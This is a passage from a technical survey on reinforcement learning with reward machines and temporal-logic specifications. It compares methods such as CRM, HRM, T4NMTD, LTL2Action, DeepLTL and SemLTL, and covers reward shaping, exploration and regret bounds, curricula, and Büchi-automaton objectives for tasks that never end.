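| Minecraft-like grid, Q-learning | 10 crafting tasks; 10 maps, 6 runs each | Same pattern, with a much larger gap to the baseline |
| Water world, Double DQN | Touch moving coloured balls in order, 10 tasks; 10 maps, 2 runs each | CRM did best; HRM was again faster at first |
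| Half-cheetah, DDPG | Run back and forth between two points; 20 runs | CRM averaged 9 laps per episode and HRM about 6 |
| Half-cheetah, DDPG | Run past four markers to a fifth; 20 runs | HRM took under 90 steps; CRM took 120 in some runs but was unreliable |

The half-cheetah tasks show where each method is strong. When running back and forth, the CRM agent learned to brake before the turning point, while the HRM agent arrived at full speed and overshot. The baseline was no better than random on this task after 30 million steps. In the second task, the only large reward was at the fifth marker. CRM's replayed steps can't include that reward until the agent physically reaches the marker, whereas HRM gives the agent a bonus at every marker. HRM's short-sightedness also does little harm here, because running to each marker as fast as possible is close to the best overall plan.

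CRM and HRM need more computation per step than the baseline. Learning all four office tasks took 2.9 seconds with the baseline, 32 with CRM and 39 with HRM. The ten water-world tasks took 3.1, 23 and 37 hours, respectively. These are the worst cases, because with several tasks the learner replays each step in every state of every task's machine. The extra updates can run in parallel, and for a physical robot, saving steps may matter far more than saving processor time.

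### Decomposing by proposition

If an automaton has dozens of transitions, HRM has dozens of options to learn. *T4NMTD* (Miao, Lu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) groups transitions by the propositions that trigger them. Getting coffee before the mail and getting it after the mail are then the same sub-task, since both make *coffee* true. The number of sub-tasks is at most twice the number of propositions, however many transitions the automaton has.

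Each sub-task has its own neural networks and its own copy of the environment, and they all train in parallel. When one learner completes a transition, the program saves the resulting state as a starting point for the learner that should take over. The office learner can therefore practise from places where the agent actually picks up coffee. A higher-level table estimates which sub-task is best in each automaton state.

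The method also addresses the short-sightedness of HRM. When a learner completes a transition, it uses the next sub-task's network instead of its own to calculate the value of the state it has reached. In the corridor with two machines, the coffee learner would use the office learner's estimates, which are higher in cell 7 than in cell 0. Miao and colleagues found that removing this step worsened performance on all the tasks.

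The experiments covered eight tasks in four environments, with automata of 5 to 26 states and ten runs per task. T4NMTD succeeded in every run, taking 0.8 to 4.9 million steps on average, depending on the task. QRM succeeded in every run of one water-world task but never on six of the other seven tasks, and HRM never succeeded on six of the eight. The strongest competitor, a modular version of DDPG with one learner per automaton state, solved the first four tasks in every run and never solved the other four. On one of the four it solved, it took 0.8 million steps, the same as T4NMTD.

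Miao and colleagues blame the poor results of QRM and HRM on counterfactual replays, which they say generate inaccurate experiences. This is hard to reconcile with the convergence proof, since a replayed step is accurate whenever the labels and the environment's state are. Another possible cause is T4NMTD's reward shaping (extra rewards for progress through the automaton), which they gave to every baseline. A different form of shaping had made every method worse in Toro Icarte and colleagues' water world. HRM also failed completely on a half-cheetah task with three subgoals in a fixed order, although its best result in the earlier experiments was on a chain of five. The two tasks have different rules, so these results don't directly contradict each other, but they make the comparison with HRM less convincing. The tests that removed parts of T4NMTD are better evidence for its design.

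T4NMTD can also reuse its sub-task networks when the task changes. When Miao and colleagues tried this, the method still had to train on the new task, but training converged more than 2.67 times faster than from scratch.

### Giving the policy the formula

Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026), in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*, point out that a policy trained for one automaton works only with that automaton. A warehouse robot, for example, needs retraining before it can collect a different item. State number 3 may mean "go to the office" in one automaton and "find the mail" in another, so a policy that takes the state's number as input cannot transfer its skills between them. The alternative is to train one policy on many tasks and give it a description of what remains to be done.

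Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021), in *LTL2Action*, use the formula itself as the description. After each step, the program reduces it to what the rest of the trace must still satisfy, as in the construction of the coffee automaton. This procedure is called progression. For "until", the rule is

prog(σ, φ U ψ) = prog(σ, ψ) ∨ (prog(σ, φ) ∧ φ U ψ),

where σ is the set of propositions true at this step. In words, either ψ is satisfied now, or φ is satisfied now and the whole "until" formula still applies. The formula ¬plant U office stays the same on an empty square, becomes "true" at the office, and becomes "false" if the agent touches the plant first. The agent receives 1 when its formula becomes "true" and −1 when it becomes "false".

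The learner works with each environment state paired with the part of the formula still to be satisfied. Vaezipoor and colleagues proved that an optimal policy on these pairs does as well as the best policy that can use the entire history. A graph neural network, which is designed for data made of nodes and links, takes the formula as a tree of operators and propositions and converts it into a list of numbers for the policy.

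Seeing the whole formula helps an agent when an early choice limits later ones. In one small map, two rooms each contain a blue square, but one also has a red square and the other a green one. The doors lock behind the agent. The task is either "blue, then red" or "blue, then green". An agent given the full formula can always choose the correct room, while an agent given only the next subgoal, "blue", has to guess and succeeds half the time.

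The main experiments used LetterWorld, a 7-by-7 grid in which each of 12 letters appears twice. Tasks consisted of several sequences of letters that the agent could interleave, with more than 5 × 10³⁹ possible combinations. On new tasks the same size as those in training, the agent earned an average reward of 1.0, the maximum. When the longest sequences grew from 5 letters to 15, it still earned 0.98. A network that received the original formula without progression dropped from 0.87 to 0.03.

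The version that received information only about the next useful letters also did well, earning 1.0 on tasks of the training size and 0.94 on the longer ones. Its discounted return on the training-size tasks was lower (0.40 compared with 0.48), so it finished the tasks but took longer. In an open grid with two copies of every letter, a poor early choice usually adds a few steps and rarely makes the task impossible.

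### Whole plans or one subgoal at a time

*DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) returns to the automaton but describes each state by the paths from it to acceptance. A search finds these paths and turns each into a sequence of things to reach and things to avoid. For example, the sequence from the start of the coffee task is "reach coffee, avoid the plant", then "reach the office, avoid the plant". The policy trains on random sequences like this, beginning with short ones, without needing a formula. Given a new formula, the program builds its automaton, estimates how promising each sequence is from the agent's current position, and passes the best one to the policy. DeepLTL uses Büchi automata, so it also handles tasks that never end.

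Jackermeier and Abate trained each method for 15 million steps and tested it on 16 finite tasks in LetterWorld and two continuous worlds. Success rates ranged from 86 to 100 percent for DeepLTL, from 7 to 100 percent for LTL2Action, and from 0 to 100 percent for GCRL-LTL. *Jaxolotl* (2026), a benchmark suite, describes GCRL-LTL as training a policy to reach single propositions and then searching the automaton for an order in which to visit them. On one task in ZoneEnv, where a simulated robot moves between coloured areas, DeepLTL needed about 303 steps and GCRL-LTL needed 452.

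DeepLTL treats every set of true propositions as a separate goal. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2025) replaces these sets with Boolean formulas, so a policy that has learned to achieve *a* and *b* separately can use both skills the first time it is given "*a* and *b*".

*GenZ-LTL*, the method in *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025), instead gives the policy only the current subgoal. On four ZoneEnv formulas it succeeded 95 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for DeepLTL, which had reached at least 90 percent on every ZoneEnv task in its own paper. Results therefore depend heavily on the choice of formulas. One plausible reason for the gap is that an unfamiliar formula can consist of familiar subgoals even when the full sequence is unlike anything in the training data. But a policy that sees only the current subgoal can solve the locked-room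 problem only by luck. Shared benchmarks such as *Jaxolotl* and *SpecRLBench* (2026) should make it easier to see which weakness matters more.

### Automata too large to build in advance

DeepLTL's search has to build the whole automaton and list the paths through it before the agent can move, which is a problem when the automaton is large. SemLTL, a method by Abate and colleagues, avoids this by using a translation that labels each automaton state with the formulas still to be satisfied, so the program can create a state only when the agent reaches it.

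The policy receives numbers calculated from those formulas. One set measures how far each proposition would advance the task. The program treats each temporal subformula as a separate yes-or-no variable and calculates the fraction of combinations that make the formula true. For F coffee ∧ F mail, one combination out of four works, which gives 0.25. After the agent gets coffee, only F mail remains and the value rises to 0.5, so coffee scores +0.25. This measure is rough and can give a positive value to a formula that is impossible to satisfy. It also covers only the next step, so a second set of numbers indicates which propositions will matter after each possible next one. In a version of the locked-room problem with one-way conveyor belts, the agent succeeded half the time without this second set and learned the optimal policy with it.

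The table gives success rates in LetterWorld, averaged over five training runs with 500 test episodes each. "Timed out" means the program failed to choose even one action within 600 seconds.

| Tasks | Average automaton size | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | SemLTL | States SemLTL built |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small tasks from earlier work | 9 states | 67% | 98% | 98% | 4.1 |
| Letters in order, with a different one to avoid at each stage | 233 | 57% | timed out | 99% | 5.4 |
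| Letters in order, with one to avoid throughout | 1,072 | 12% | timed out | 91% | 6.8 |
| Reach a goal while responding to triggers | 300 | 74% | timed out | 100% | 2.8 |

For these finite tasks, SemLTL and LTL2Action track the same remaining formula, so the difference between them comes from how they encode it as numbers. SemLTL and DeepLTL do equally well on the small tasks, and SemLTL's advantage is mainly on larger ones. The last column also qualifies the earlier concern about automaton size. An automaton can have a thousand states while a single episode passes through about seven, and a policy that generalises across formulas doesn't have to learn each of the other states separately.

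### Choosing the training tasks

Policies can take reward machines as input too. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) encode the machine as a graph and train the agent on many combinations of machine and map. When they drew machines and maps independently at random, only 2.7 percent of the combinations were solvable. For example, a task might involve a red door when the map has none. An agent trained on these combinations solved almost nothing.

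Their method, ATLAS, collects combinations on which the agent has done worse than its best past result suggests it could, and trains the agent on those. Impossible combinations drop out because they never earn a reward. Eventually, nearly all the collected combinations were solvable, and the agent did far better on 150 hand-designed test problems. When the researchers generated tasks using only objects present on the map, 83.4 percent of combinations were solvable, and random training did as well as ATLAS, at about 92 percent. They suggest that earlier work on formulas could rely on random tasks because its maps contained every proposition. Training on machines with several routes to the goal was harder, and success on the test problems fell by about 35 percent.

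All of these methods give the policy a formula or automaton and update it as the agent acts. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) instead trains a network to build its own record of progress, without access to the automaton. If the network's predictions are accurate enough, this record is provably equivalent to the automaton's state. The method outperformed automaton-based learners on LTL tasks and also learned a task that no finite automaton can express, in which some number of a's must be followed by the same number of b's.

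## Using the automaton to direct exploration

The methods above use the automaton as memory, and CRM also uses it to learn more from each step. A learner can use it to decide what to try next as well. The automaton for the coffee task specifies that coffee comes before the office and that touching the plant means failure. It doesn't specify where the coffee is or what the agent's actions do, so the agent has to learn both by exploring.

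### Shaping from the automaton

Potential-based shaping adds an extra reward to each step,

F = γΦ(u′) − Φ(u),

where Φ is the potential, here a number for each machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues calculate it from the reward machine alone. They treat the machine as a small MDP in which the agent can choose any set of labels σ at each step, and repeat the update

v(u) ← max over σ of [ δᵣ(u, σ) + γ v(δᵤ(u, σ)) ]

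until the values stop changing. This procedure is called value iteration. Terminal states keep the value 0. In the coffee task with γ = 0.9, an agent in q₁ (has coffee) is one step from a reward of 1, so v(q₁) = 1. The state q₀ (no coffee yet) is one step further back, so v(q₀) = 0.9.

The obvious choice, Φ = v, makes the potential rise towards the goal. Picking up the coffee then gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, and a step without progress gives 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09. Toro Icarte and colleagues instead use Φ = −v, which reverses the signs of the shaping rewards.

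| Step | Extra reward if Φ = v | Extra reward if Φ = −v |
|---|---|---|
| No progress, without coffee | −0.09 | +0.09 |
| Pick up the coffee | 0 | 0 |
| No progress, with coffee | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Deliver (on top of the usual reward of 1) | −1 | +1 |
| Touch the plant, without coffee | −0.9 | +0.9 |
| Touch the plant, with coffee | −1 | +1 |

They argue that the negative sign encourages progress, since the agent gets slightly more reward for an idle step with coffee than without it. But the agent gets less reward for picking up the coffee than for standing still, and they acknowledge that it also gets a positive reward for a bad ending.

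Neither sign changes which policy is best. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to γᵀΦ(u_T) − Φ(u₀), because the potentials in between cancel. If terminal states have potential 0, every completed episode receives the same total, −Φ(q₀), whether the agent delivers the coffee or hits the plant. An agent that stands still forever also gets that total, since its discounted extra rewards add up to −0.09 / (1 − 0.9) = −0.9. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that zero potential in terminal states is the only condition the guarantee needs when episodes are finite. This condition also means that the designer can't give the plant a lower potential than the office.

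The sign can still affect how fast the agent learns. Wiewiora showed in 2003 that this kind of shaping is equivalent to adding the potential to the learner's starting estimates. With Φ = v, a learner whose estimates start at 0 behaves as if they had started at 0.9 without coffee and 1 with it. The estimates for actions that make no progress soon fall below those for untried actions, so the agent tries those next. Part of this benefit comes from high starting estimates, which don't require an automaton.

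In Toro Icarte and colleagues' grid experiments, the value estimates started at 2, although the reward in the coffee task never exceeds 1. Their negative potential has the same effect as starting the estimates at 1.1 and 1, which are much closer to the true values. This may be why shaping helped Q-learning and CRM in the grids. Shaping made the hierarchical method worse in the office world, and the researchers were not certain why.

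### Finer potentials and uncertain labels

*RECREG* (2026), which concerns safety rules written as automata, runs value iteration with a smaller discount than the learner's. If the smaller discount is 0.8, then v(q₀) = 0.8 and picking up the coffee earns +0.1, while an idle step still earns −0.08. However, this shaping slightly destabilised learning in the paper's experiments, and the learner settled on a suboptimal policy. This can happen because the guarantee covers only which policies are optimal, and a learner may still fail to find one. A different, cycle-based form of shaping worked better.

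A potential that depends only on the machine state also doesn't guide the agent between subgoals, since every square without coffee has the same potential. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Automata-encoded Objectives* (2022) uses the conditions on the automaton's transitions to estimate the length of the shortest successful route from the agent's current state. The potential can then rise as the agent approaches the coffee. The estimate is rough because it doesn't account for walls that don't appear in those conditions.

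If the labels are unreliable, the agent may not know which state the machine is in. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) and *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) keep a probability for each machine state, and the second defines the potential as the average of the states' potentials, weighted by these probabilities. In the example above, with Φ = v, an agent that is 50 percent sure it has just picked up the coffee would have a potential of 0.95. The reward for the step would be −0.045, halfway between the rewards for progress and for standing still.

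### Steering the exploratory moves

Shaping affects exploration indirectly, by changing the rewards. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Objectives* (Kantaros and Wang, 2024) instead changes the exploratory actions directly and keeps the rewards the same. Under its (ε, δ)-greedy policy, the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value with probability 1 − ε, as usual. It takes a random action with probability δₑ and an action chosen to advance the task with probability δ_b, where δₑ + δ_b = ε.

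The learner chooses the biased action like this:

1. Before training, it removes automaton transitions that would require the robot to be in two places at once. It then counts the fewest transitions from each automaton state to an accepting one.
2. During training, it estimates how likely each action is to lead from one environment state to another, by counting what has happened so far.
3. At each step, it looks for environment states that would move the automaton one transition closer to acceptance, and finds the shortest routes to them on its learned map. It avoids states that would trigger any other change in the automaton.
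4. Among equally short routes, it picks the one it is most likely to complete, and takes the action most likely to reach the next state on that route.

Suppose a robot in a corridor must reach either exit, and both are three steps away. If the chances of making each move are 0.51, 0.9 and 1 on one side and 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 on the other, the products are 0.459 and 0.324, so the robot heads for the first exit. Because the rule compares lengths before probabilities, it can also choose a worse route, such as a two-step route with a 49 percent chance of success over a four-step route that always works.

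The method assumes a finite environment in which the robot always knows its state and its labels, and the places that matter don't move. The biased action is random at first because the robot has no map yet. The map needn't be accurate, as long as it shows which action is most likely to reach each neighbouring state. When Kantaros and Wang stopped updating the map after 30 or 100 episodes on the smaller grids, performance barely changed.

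Kantaros and Wang's main guarantee compares their biased policy with ordinary ε-greedy exploration at the same ε. If δ_b and δₑ satisfy a certain inequality, the biased policy is at least as likely to reach the next useful automaton state in the minimum number of steps. The inequality involves the true transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know, so they say the result mainly shows that suitable values exist. Reaching the next automaton state sooner also doesn't always make the whole task more likely to succeed, because the shortest path through the automaton may be hard to follow in the environment.

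They tested the method on grids of 10 × 10, 20 × 20 and 50 × 50 cells, where a move went in the intended direction 70 to 80 percent of the time. The table shows the probability of satisfying the task on the largest grid, averaged over all starting cells and five runs. The three biased versions differ in how quickly δ_b shrinks. The unbiased methods are ε-greedy, Boltzmann exploration (which favours actions with higher estimates) and UCB (which favours rarely tried ones), all with the same training time.

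| Task | Automaton states | Strong bias | Medium bias | Mild bias | Best without bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit a few places, some in order | 7 | poor | 0.58 | 0.71 | near 0 |
| Visit five places | 33 | poor | 0.55 | 0.64 | below 0.05 |
| Keep revisiting four places | 16 | poor | 0.51 | 0.45 | below 0.2 |
| Complete either of two tasks | 64 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.60 |

On the smaller grids the unbiased methods often caught up. Strong bias failed on three of the four large tasks, possibly because the agent kept following one promising route and explored too little of the rest of the grid. It's also hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the automaton, since the biased agent learns a map and the three unbiased methods don't.

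### Learning the map once

The environment behaves the same way in every machine state, so a map of it learned in one machine state can be reused in the others. R-Max, a standard model-based method, assumes that every action it hasn't tried often enough leads to the highest possible reward, which draws the agent towards unfamiliar actions. On the product MDP, R-Max has to try each action separately in every machine state. Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes*, avoid this repetition with QR-Max, which learns the environment's transitions once and the machine's transitions separately.

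The 5-by-5 grid task has four moves and three machine states. If the learner needs ten samples of each move in each state, R-Max on the product needs 25 × 3 × 4 × 10 = 3,000 samples. QR-Max needs 25 × 4 × 10 = 1,000 for the environment, plus at most 75 for the machine, since one observation of each deterministic transition is enough. QR-Max doesn't need the machine's transitions in advance, but it must observe the machine's current state.

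In tests on five maps with seven reward machines each, QR-Max needed 10 to 100 times fewer samples than R-Max, QRM and several other methods. Like R-Max, it is guaranteed, with high probability, to act nearly optimally on all but a limited number of steps, and that number grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

### Regret bounds

Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret*, measure the cost of exploration as regret. If g* is the highest average reward per step that any policy can achieve in the long run, the regret after T steps is

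R(T) = T g* − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T),

the reward the agent has missed by not knowing the best policy from the start. There is no discounting and there are no separate episodes. The agent sees the machine's state but has to learn the transition probabilities of both the environment and the machine, which may be random.

Their algorithm, UCRL-PRM, keeps a range of plausible values for these probabilities and follows the best policy for the most favourable case. With high probability, its regret is at most of order

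D √((Q²E + O²A) T),

ignoring logarithmic factors. O, A and Q are the numbers of environment states, actions and machine states, and E is the largest number of label sets that matter in any one machine state. D is the diameter of the product MDP. To find it, take the quickest policy for getting from one product state to another, work out how many steps it needs on average, and choose the pair of states for which this number is largest.

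UCRL2, a standard algorithm of the same type, has a bound of order D Q O √(AT) when it runs on the product without using the product's structure. With 100 environment states, 4 actions, 10 machine states and E = 3, the bounds are about 200 D√T for UCRL-PRM and 2,000 D√T for UCRL2. UCRL-PRM's bound is smaller by nearly a factor of Q because the learner does not have to relearn the environment in each machine state.

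For deterministic machines, the bound improves to order √(c O A T). The constant c depends on a restricted diameter, which counts only travel between product states whose machine state could come next from the agent's current position. For each environment state, the largest restricted diameter over all machine states is squared, and c is the sum of these squares. In the worst case this again saves a factor of about Q over UCRL2. If the machine's states form a large ring and the agent can move only between neighbours, the saving can reach Q², because crossing the ring takes much longer than moving one place along it. Over very long runs, the savings shrink to √Q and Q^1.5 compared with a version of UCRL2 that uses equally tight estimates.

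Bourel and colleagues also show that, on some problems with deterministic machines, every algorithm has a regret of at least order √(D O A T), so a gap remains between the two results. The bounds require that the agent can reach any product state from any other. They don't cover the coffee task if touching the plant leaves the machine in a failure state forever, because D is then infinite, but they would cover a version that starts again after each failure.

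### Easier versions first

A curriculum reduces exploration by changing the environment during training. ATLAS chose combinations of machines and maps. *Reward-Machine-Guided, Self-Paced Reinforcement Learning* (Koprulu and Topcu, 2023) keeps one machine and varies the map. In its running example, the agent must go through a door, take a key from a box, open a second door and reach a goal without hitting the walls. The positions of the two doors vary.

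In self-paced learning, the program repeatedly adjusts the probabilities of the door positions. It favours positions where the agent already earns high returns, but a penalty pulls the probabilities back towards those of the final task, and a limit keeps each change small. Existing versions failed on long tasks like this one. Giving the agent the reward machine's state was enough for it to complete them.

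Koprulu and Topcu then used the machine to guide the curriculum as well. For each transition, they worked out which features of the map can affect it. For example, the first door's position affects when the agent passes that door, but not when it passes the second. This shortened the curriculum by up to a quarter and reduced its variation between runs by up to four orders of magnitude. The designer must be able to rearrange the environment, which usually means using a simulator.

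### Novelty bonuses and memory

Another common way to encourage exploration is to give the agent a bonus for seeing something new. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (August 2026), Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen tested whether such bonuses help agents that must learn their own memory. The agents never received a reward machine. The researchers used reward machines afterwards to analyse what an agent could learn from each task's reward.

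The experiments combined two exploration bonuses, E3B and NovelD, with five neural networks that have memory and one that doesn't. In MysteryPath, the agent must find an invisible path, and each wrong step sends it back to the start. In MemoryS13, it must look at an object and later choose the matching one at a junction, where guessing succeeds half the time. In TinyReproduce, it sees ten symbols and must repeat them in reverse. The table gives success rates without a bonus and with E3B, averaged over ten runs.

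| Network | MysteryPath | MemoryS13 | TinyReproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 14% → 18% | 50% → 92% | 90% → 90% |
| LSTM | 14% → 17% | 50% → 98% | 91% → 93% |
| Mamba-2 | 20% → 34% | 86% → 76% | 1% → 1% |
| RetNet | 16% → 56% | 49% → 91% | 0% → 0% |
| GatedDeltaNet | 17% → 63% | 76% → 97% | 33% → 31% |
| No memory | 6% → 0% | 35% → 50% | 0% → 0% |

Reward machines help explain the differences. The one for MysteryPath needs a single non-terminal state, because the reward depends only on reaching the goal. The agent has to remember the path but is never directly rewarded for doing so, so the bonus helps mainly the networks that are good at remembering long sequences. The machine for MemoryS13 stores which object the agent saw, a single bit that most of the networks can learn to keep once the bonus leads the agent to look. In TinyReproduce the symbols appear whatever the agent does, so there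 is nothing to explore. Malegaonkar and colleagues prove a theorem that accounts for this last case, but their explanation of the difference between the first two is based on experiments with one learning algorithm.

They also changed the rewards in MysteryPath. A small penalty for each step off the path, which an agent that knows the path never incurs, reduced every network to 0 percent because the agents stopped exploring. Either bonus brought RetNet and GatedDeltaNet back to between 55 and 59 percent. When the agents instead received 0.1 for each step forward along the path, RetNet reached 75 percent without a bonus and 61 percent with E3B. Unlike the shaping above, neither bonus comes from a potential, so both can change which policy is best.

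## Tasks that never end

A security robot might have to keep visiting rooms A and B forever without ever entering room C. In LTL, the task is

G F a ∧ G F b ∧ G ¬c.

On a finite trace, the formula would only require the robot to stay out of room C and finish in A and B at the same time. On infinite traces it has the intended meaning, but no finite stretch of behaviour proves that the robot satisfies it. After a thousand rounds, the robot could still stop in room A for good. But entering room C violates the formula immediately. The learner can therefore observe failures but never a success, which makes it hard to decide what to reward.

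### Büchi automata and the choice of when to jump

A Büchi automaton reads an infinite trace and accepts it if it passes through accepting states infinitely often. Some versions mark transitions as accepting instead of states. The patrol automaton tracks *a*, then *b*, then *a* again, with the transition on *b* marked as accepting, and moves to a trap state if *c* occurs. A robot that patrols forever triggers the accepting transition infinitely often, while a robot that stops or enters room C triggers it only finitely many times.

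This automaton is deterministic, but no deterministic Büchi automaton can express F G a, "from some point on, stay in room A". If one existed, we could feed it steps with *a* until it reached an accepting state, which it would have to do eventually because staying in A forever satisfies the formula. We could then feed it one step without *a*, followed by more steps with *a* until it reached an accepting state again, and repeat this forever. The automaton would accept the resulting trace, even though the trace leaves room A infinitely often and so violates the formula.

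A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA) solves this with a limited kind of choice. Its states form two parts. In the initial part, the automaton follows the labels deterministically but also offers jumps, written ε, into the final part. All accepting states are in the final part, where every transition is deterministic and none leads back. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, give an LDBA for F G a with three states:

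| State | If *a* is true | If *a* is false | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: not yet committed | 0 | 0 | to 1 |
| 1: committed (accepting) | 1 | 2 | none |
| 2: failed | 2 | 2 | none |

In the product MDP, the jump is an extra action that changes the automaton's state but not the environment's. The agent should jump once it can stay in room A from then on. If it jumps too early, the next step outside A leads to state 2, and if it never jumps, it never reaches an accepting state. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes the jump as a guess about the future. The agent can't take back a wrong guess, but it can guess differently in the next episode.

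Ordinary nondeterministic Büchi automata may require guesses at every step. For example, an automaton might require the agent to predict each coin toss and trap it after a wrong prediction. This automaton accepts every sequence of tosses, because some series of predictions fits each one, but an agent that can't see the future will end up in the trap. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) therefore uses LDBAs from a translation that avoids this problem. With these, the best policy on the product also maximizes the probability of satisfying the original formula. The method covers all ω-regular objectives, which are the conditions on infinite traces that Büchi automata can express. These include everything in LTL.

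Deterministic Rabin automata can express the same objectives without guessing. A Rabin automaton has pairs of transition sets (Bᵢ, Gᵢ) and accepts if, for at least one pair, transitions in Gᵢ keep recurring and transitions in Bᵢ eventually stop. In 2014, Sadigh and colleagues turned each pair into a reward function, with positive rewards for Gᵢ and negative ones for Bᵢ.

Hahn and colleagues found a four-cell grid where this fails. The robot must settle in either of two good cells and never enter a forbidden one. Its first move takes it to one of the good cells at random, so it is certain to succeed if it then rests. But each Rabin pair rewards settling in only one of the two. If the robot lands in the other, it does better under that reward by moving on, at the risk of entering the forbidden cell. If both good cells are equally likely, the best policy for either pair succeeds only two times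 in three.

Rabin automata can also be larger than limit-deterministic ones. Cai, Xiao and colleagues (2021) note in *Reinforcement Learning with Soft Temporal Logic Constraints Using Limit-Deterministic Generalized Büchi Automaton* that the size of a Rabin automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, whereas for many formulas the size of a limit-deterministic automaton is only exponential.

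### When discounting favours the loop that fails

The simplest reward is 1 for each visit to an accepting state. Suppose the agent can choose between two loops. Loop 1 always reaches an accepting state every 100 steps. Loop 2 reaches one at each step with probability 0.99 and otherwise fails permanently. The probability that Loop 2 has not failed after n steps is 0.99ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, so Loop 2 satisfies the task with probability 0, while Loop 1 satisfies it with probability 1.

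The expected discounted returns are γ⁹⁹ / (1 − γ¹⁰⁰) for Loop 1 and 0.99 / (1 − 0.99γ) for Loop 2.

| Discount factor γ | Loop 1 | Loop 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.6 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 9.5 | 90.1 |
| 0.9999 | 99.5 | 98.0 |
| 0.99999 | 999.5 | 98.9 |

Loop 2 looks better until γ reaches about 0.9999. For a safe loop of length L and a risky one that fails with a small probability q at each step, the crossover is at roughly γ = 1 − q/L. The learner knows neither q nor L in advance. Setting γ extremely close to 1 as a precaution makes learning slow and can make it unstable, as Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*.

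Even a discount factor close to 1 does not always help. In an example from Voloshin and colleagues, action A always leads to a loop that reaches an accepting state every two steps. Action B leads with probability α to an accepting state that recurs at every step, and otherwise to a dead end. The returns are 1/(1 − γ²) for A and α/(1 − γ) for B. If α is 0.9, B has the higher return for every γ above about 0.11, although it fails one time in ten and A never does. Raising γ corrects the earlier choice between loops because Loop 2 is certain to fail eventually. Here the risk occurs only once, and B's more frequent rewards outweigh it even when γ is close to 1.

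### Counting returns instead of time

A Büchi condition requires the agent to keep returning to accepting states, however long each return takes. Hahn and colleagues encode this by adding a target state to the environment. Each accepting transition leads there with probability 1 − ζ, with ζ between 0 and 1; otherwise the run continues as before. The agent then maximises its probability of reaching the target. A run with k accepting transitions reaches it with probability 1 − ζᵏ, and a run with infinitely many reaches it with probability 1.

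With ζ = 0.99, Loop 1 reaches the target with probability 1 and Loop 2 with probability 0.50. With ζ = 0.999, Loop 2's probability drops to 0.09. In the example from Voloshin and colleagues, A scores 1 and B scores 0.9, so the agent also chooses correctly.

Hahn and colleagues prove that, for every ζ above some threshold, a policy that maximises the probability of reaching the target also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. For a given policy, reaching the target is at least as likely as satisfying the formula, and the difference is at most (1 − ζ)f, where f is the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles into its long-term behaviour. Only finitely many policies need comparing, so a large enough ζ makes this difference smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best. If some policy satisfies the formula with certainty, any ζ works.

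In practice, ζ may still have to be high. One of the 21 test models offers a choice between two chains of states. The first has accepting transitions along the way but ends where there are none, while the second has none along the way but ends where they recur forever. With 20,000 episodes of 80 steps, Q-learning rated the chains equally when ζ was low, and a policy that mixed them succeeded half the time. As ζ approached 1, the learner switched to the second chain, which is correct and which, according to the theorem, it should have chosen at every ζ.

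Bozkurt and colleagues point out that, without discounting, Q-learning can also get stuck on wrong values. For example, if every estimate starts at 1, no update ever lowers any of them. They solve this with two discount factors. An accepting state gives a reward of 1 − γ_B and discounts the future by γ_B, while every other state gives no reward and discounts by γ. As both factors approach 1, γ must approach it faster, so that (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) goes to zero.

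They prove that the value of each state then converges to the probability of satisfying the formula from there, and that the optimal policy is correct once γ passes some threshold below 1. With the settings in their experiments, γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, the value at an accepting state is about 0.91 in Loop 1 and 0.50 in Loop 2. These values rank the two loops correctly, but the true probabilities are 1 and 0.

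Tests of the method used two small grids where the robot slipped sideways 20 percent of the time. In one, the shortest route to safety carried a 20 percent risk of entering an unsafe cell, and after 100,000 episodes the robot had learned a detour that avoided the risk entirely. In the other, the robot learned to keep checking on a baby, return to its charger and alert an adult if the baby woke. The automaton for this task had 47 states, and its product with the grid had 940.

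Voloshin and colleagues' eventual discounting gives a reward of 1 at each accepting state and applies the discount γ only there. With K visits to accepting states, the return is (1 − γᴷ)/(1 − γ). Multiplying this by 1 − γ gives the probability of reaching the target in Hahn and colleagues' construction, with γ in place of ζ. Bozkurt and colleagues' return also takes this form if time spent outside accepting states is not discounted. The three methods therefore have almost the same objective. Eventual discounting omits the small discount that Bozkurt and colleagues apply outside accepting states, so their warning about Q-learning applies to it too.

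The analysis by Voloshin and colleagues adds a bound for any given γ. The learned objective's best policy falls short of the highest possible satisfaction probability by at most

2 log(1/γ) × O,

where O is the largest expected number of accepting visits, over all policies, on runs that eventually fail. Loop 2 makes 99 such visits on average. If no policy makes more, keeping the loss below 0.05 requires a γ of about 0.99975. The learner doesn't normally know O, however.

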